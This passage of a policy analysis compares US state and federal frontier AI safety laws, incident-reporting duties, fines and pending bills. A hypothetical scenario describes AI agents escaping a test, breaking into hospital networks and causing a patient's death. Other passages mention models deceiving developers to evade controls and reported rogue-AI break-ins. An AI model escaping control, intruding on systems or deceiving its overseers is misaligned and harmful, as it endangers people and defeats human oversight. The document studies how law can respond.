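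The state laws could also make federal guidance legally enforceable. Each lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting rules by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has approved as at least as strict. In Illinois, the federal rules must also require audits. A developer that chooses this route violates state law if it breaks the federal standard. Trump's task force can only ask companies to report rogue behavior. But if it published a strict enough standard, California could approve it and then fine a large developer that chose to follow it and failed to comply.

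### An incident that the company hides

Suppose on March 1, 2028, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue discovers that agents running on an unreleased model have escaped a test. The agents have broken into hospital networks in California, New York and Illinois, and a patient has died because a system failed. The executives close the gap that let the agents escape and tell no one outside the company.

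The voluntary testing scheme under Executive Order 14409 concerns access before release and does not require incident reports. The White House accord calls for reports to a committee of the company's board, not to the government. The task force told companies to report rogue behavior, but failing to report it would not by itself break a federal law. The Federal Trade Commission would have a case only if the company had misled its customers, for example by advertising that its controls had never failed.

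**Order based on a reporting statute.** Suppose instead that a president had used the Defense Production Act to require incident reports and that courts had accepted this. Willfully failing to report would then be a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The prison term would worry executives more than any state fine. But a company would have to report the incident only if the Commerce Department's request covered it. Biden's order asked for the results of safety tests, and a company could argue that this did not include an accident during some other kind of test. If reports were quarterly, officials might also not hear of the death for weeks.

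**State laws.** A loss of control that causes death is a critical safety incident in all three states. If the company understood on March 1 what had happened, its reports are due by March 4 in New York and Illinois and by March 16 in California. New York's law covers only models that people develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, but the agents' activity inside a New York hospital's computers would probably be enough. The maximum fine for one missed report in each state is:

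$1 million + $1 million + $1 million = $3 million

That is 0.006 percent of the company's revenue. If the company had already violated the New York and Illinois laws, the maximum would be $7 million. The attorneys general could add claims if the company had also ignored its own framework or lied about the risk. Even so, the fines alone would not deter a company that expected the news to cost it billions of dollars in sales.

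Someone also has to find out about the incident. A member of the safety team could report it to California's attorney general under SB 53's whistleblower protection, and a hospital could file its own report. The Illinois auditor might also discover it. The audit doesn't cover the separate duty to report, but it does cover the developer's framework, which has to explain how the company identifies and responds to such incidents.

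If the agents broke into the same hospitals but nobody was hurt, loss of control would not by itself require a report under any of the three laws. The company would have to report only if the model had deceived it to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company could quite possibly stay silent without breaking the law. The task force's request is broader on this point than the statutes, but ignoring it carries no penalty.

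The break-in at Hugging Face, which California officials judged to be below SB 53's threshold, was close to this second case. The Legislature chose to leave this gap, since its analysis lists an amendment that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, thinks Newsom should have signed it.

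No fine under SB 53 is publicly known, and the other two laws are not yet in force, so the best evidence so far of how these laws work is the Hugging Face case, which is discouraging. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). By December, less than a year after the law took effect, legislators were reviewing it (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026). One disadvantage of putting the details in a statute is that an agency can't widen a definition to deal with a new kind of incident. New York reduced this problem by letting its new office consider additional reporting requirements.

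### The federal proposals

Congress could set the same rules for the whole country, and it could give the president powers over model releases that no executive order can create. It has not passed a frontier AI safety law. Any bill that has not passed when the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027, expires and must be reintroduced.

The most detailed bipartisan proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes the draft as a way to gather comments before they formally introduce the bill. Newsweek reported in December that they had still not introduced it.

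The draft would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year, compared with once a year under Illinois's requirement. Press accounts describe no power to block a release.

In return, the draft bill would bar states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would almost certainly displace the rules on safety frameworks in California, New York and Illinois. It is less clear whether a duty to report an accident with a finished model "targets" development. Colorado's law on automated decisions would be more likely to survive, because it mostly concerns how businesses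 use AI.

Limiting the draft to frontier developers may help it pass. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that earlier, broader bills failed because of political obstacles. But unions, consumer groups and House Democrats opposed the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

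Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the outside evaluators who test models would not need a license. The government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than legislation already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

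Under the court requirement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have had to show a judge his evidence before he restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, and on the public record he would probably have lost. The requirement is a good protection against arbitrary decisions, but "imminent" is a demanding standard for a model whose worst abilities testers may not fully understand. A better rule would let officials act for a few days and then require them to convince a judge, as California does when officials cut phone service in an emergency.

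The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Because the act would ban these systems outright, the government would not need to assess each release. State safety laws could remain in force alongside the ban unless Congress expressly displaced them. In November, Reason argued that the ban would criminalize today's AI, a serious objection if the listed traits are that broad. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress.

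The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, falls between these proposals. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing program and forbid them to deploy a system if they refused, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. The New York and Illinois maximum for a repeated violation equals three days of penalties at that rate. The bill has not passed either.

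CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, still has no statute of its own. Two 2024 bills, the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act and Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act, would have written such a center into law. Committees approved both, but neither passed into law. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that Obernolte's new draft would codify existing federal programs. A statute would make CAISI harder for a president to close and easier for Congress to fund, but companies could still refuse its tests unless Congress also made testing compulsory.

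### Whether orders delay laws or prepare them

Critics worry that orders make laws less likely. A governor or president who signs an order gets credit for acting, the public relaxes, and companies can ask legislators to wait for the studies the order calls for. When the order proves weak or a successor revokes it, the legislature has lost time. The headline of LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) suggests this reading of the September order by adding that Newsom had rejected a tougher law.

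Defenders of executive orders reply that legislators rarely know enough to regulate a new technology well. An order can assemble experts, train officials and try out definitions in a few months, and a legislature can then write a better law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait.

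The federal record gives little support to the critics' claim that executive orders take pressure off Congress. If Biden's order had done so, its revocation in January 2025 should have restored the pressure. But no federal order on frontier safety replaced it for more than sixteen months, and Congress still passed no frontier safety law, just as it had passed none before the order. Partisan disagreement and the dispute over state laws explain Congress's inaction better than complacency does.

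In California the critics have a stronger case, but mainly against Newsom's veto of SB 1047. That bill would have taken effect a year before SB 53, so the expert group Newsom offered instead did replace a law for a time. The group's report then helped produce SB 53, as Senator Scott Wiener acknowledges in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. This does little to support defenders of executive orders, because Newsom created the group without one.

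The defenders' best evidence is the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which Biden's officials chose as an interim measure in 2023. Trump revoked the order fifteen months later, but three state laws now use the same figure to define a frontier model. The officials had given legislators a starting definition precise enough for a company to apply before training. Legislators also adopted the threshold's weakness as a measure of danger, which SB 53 tries to correct by requiring a state agency to recommend each year whether to update the definition.

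Executive orders meant to hold back state laws have not stopped them. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of Trump's December 2025 order, and Illinois followed in July. Federal pressure may have encouraged New York to stay close to California's model, but the reason Hochul gave was the lack of specificity.

Newsom's September order produced the November report, and AB 1 and SB 27 were among the bills that followed in December. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who supports both bills, writes in *RTFB* that AB 1 brings SB 53 closer to what it should have been. SB 27, Becker's bill to limit developers' use of computing power, would also delay the use of new models in AI research. Mowshowitz would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier but changed his mind because AI is advancing so fast. This suggests that AI's rapid progress did more than the order to make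 these bills possible, though the report gave legislators proposals to work from.

Much of the relevant evidence is inside the companies. A governor can't order them to hand it over, but a statute can, so passing a law can be a way to gather evidence, which both sides of this argument tend to treat as something that happens beforehand. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is sound only if the law collects the right information. From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the first summary contains almost nothing after a year of publicized break-ins by AI agents, legislators will have good evidence that their definition of a critical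 safety incident is too narrow.
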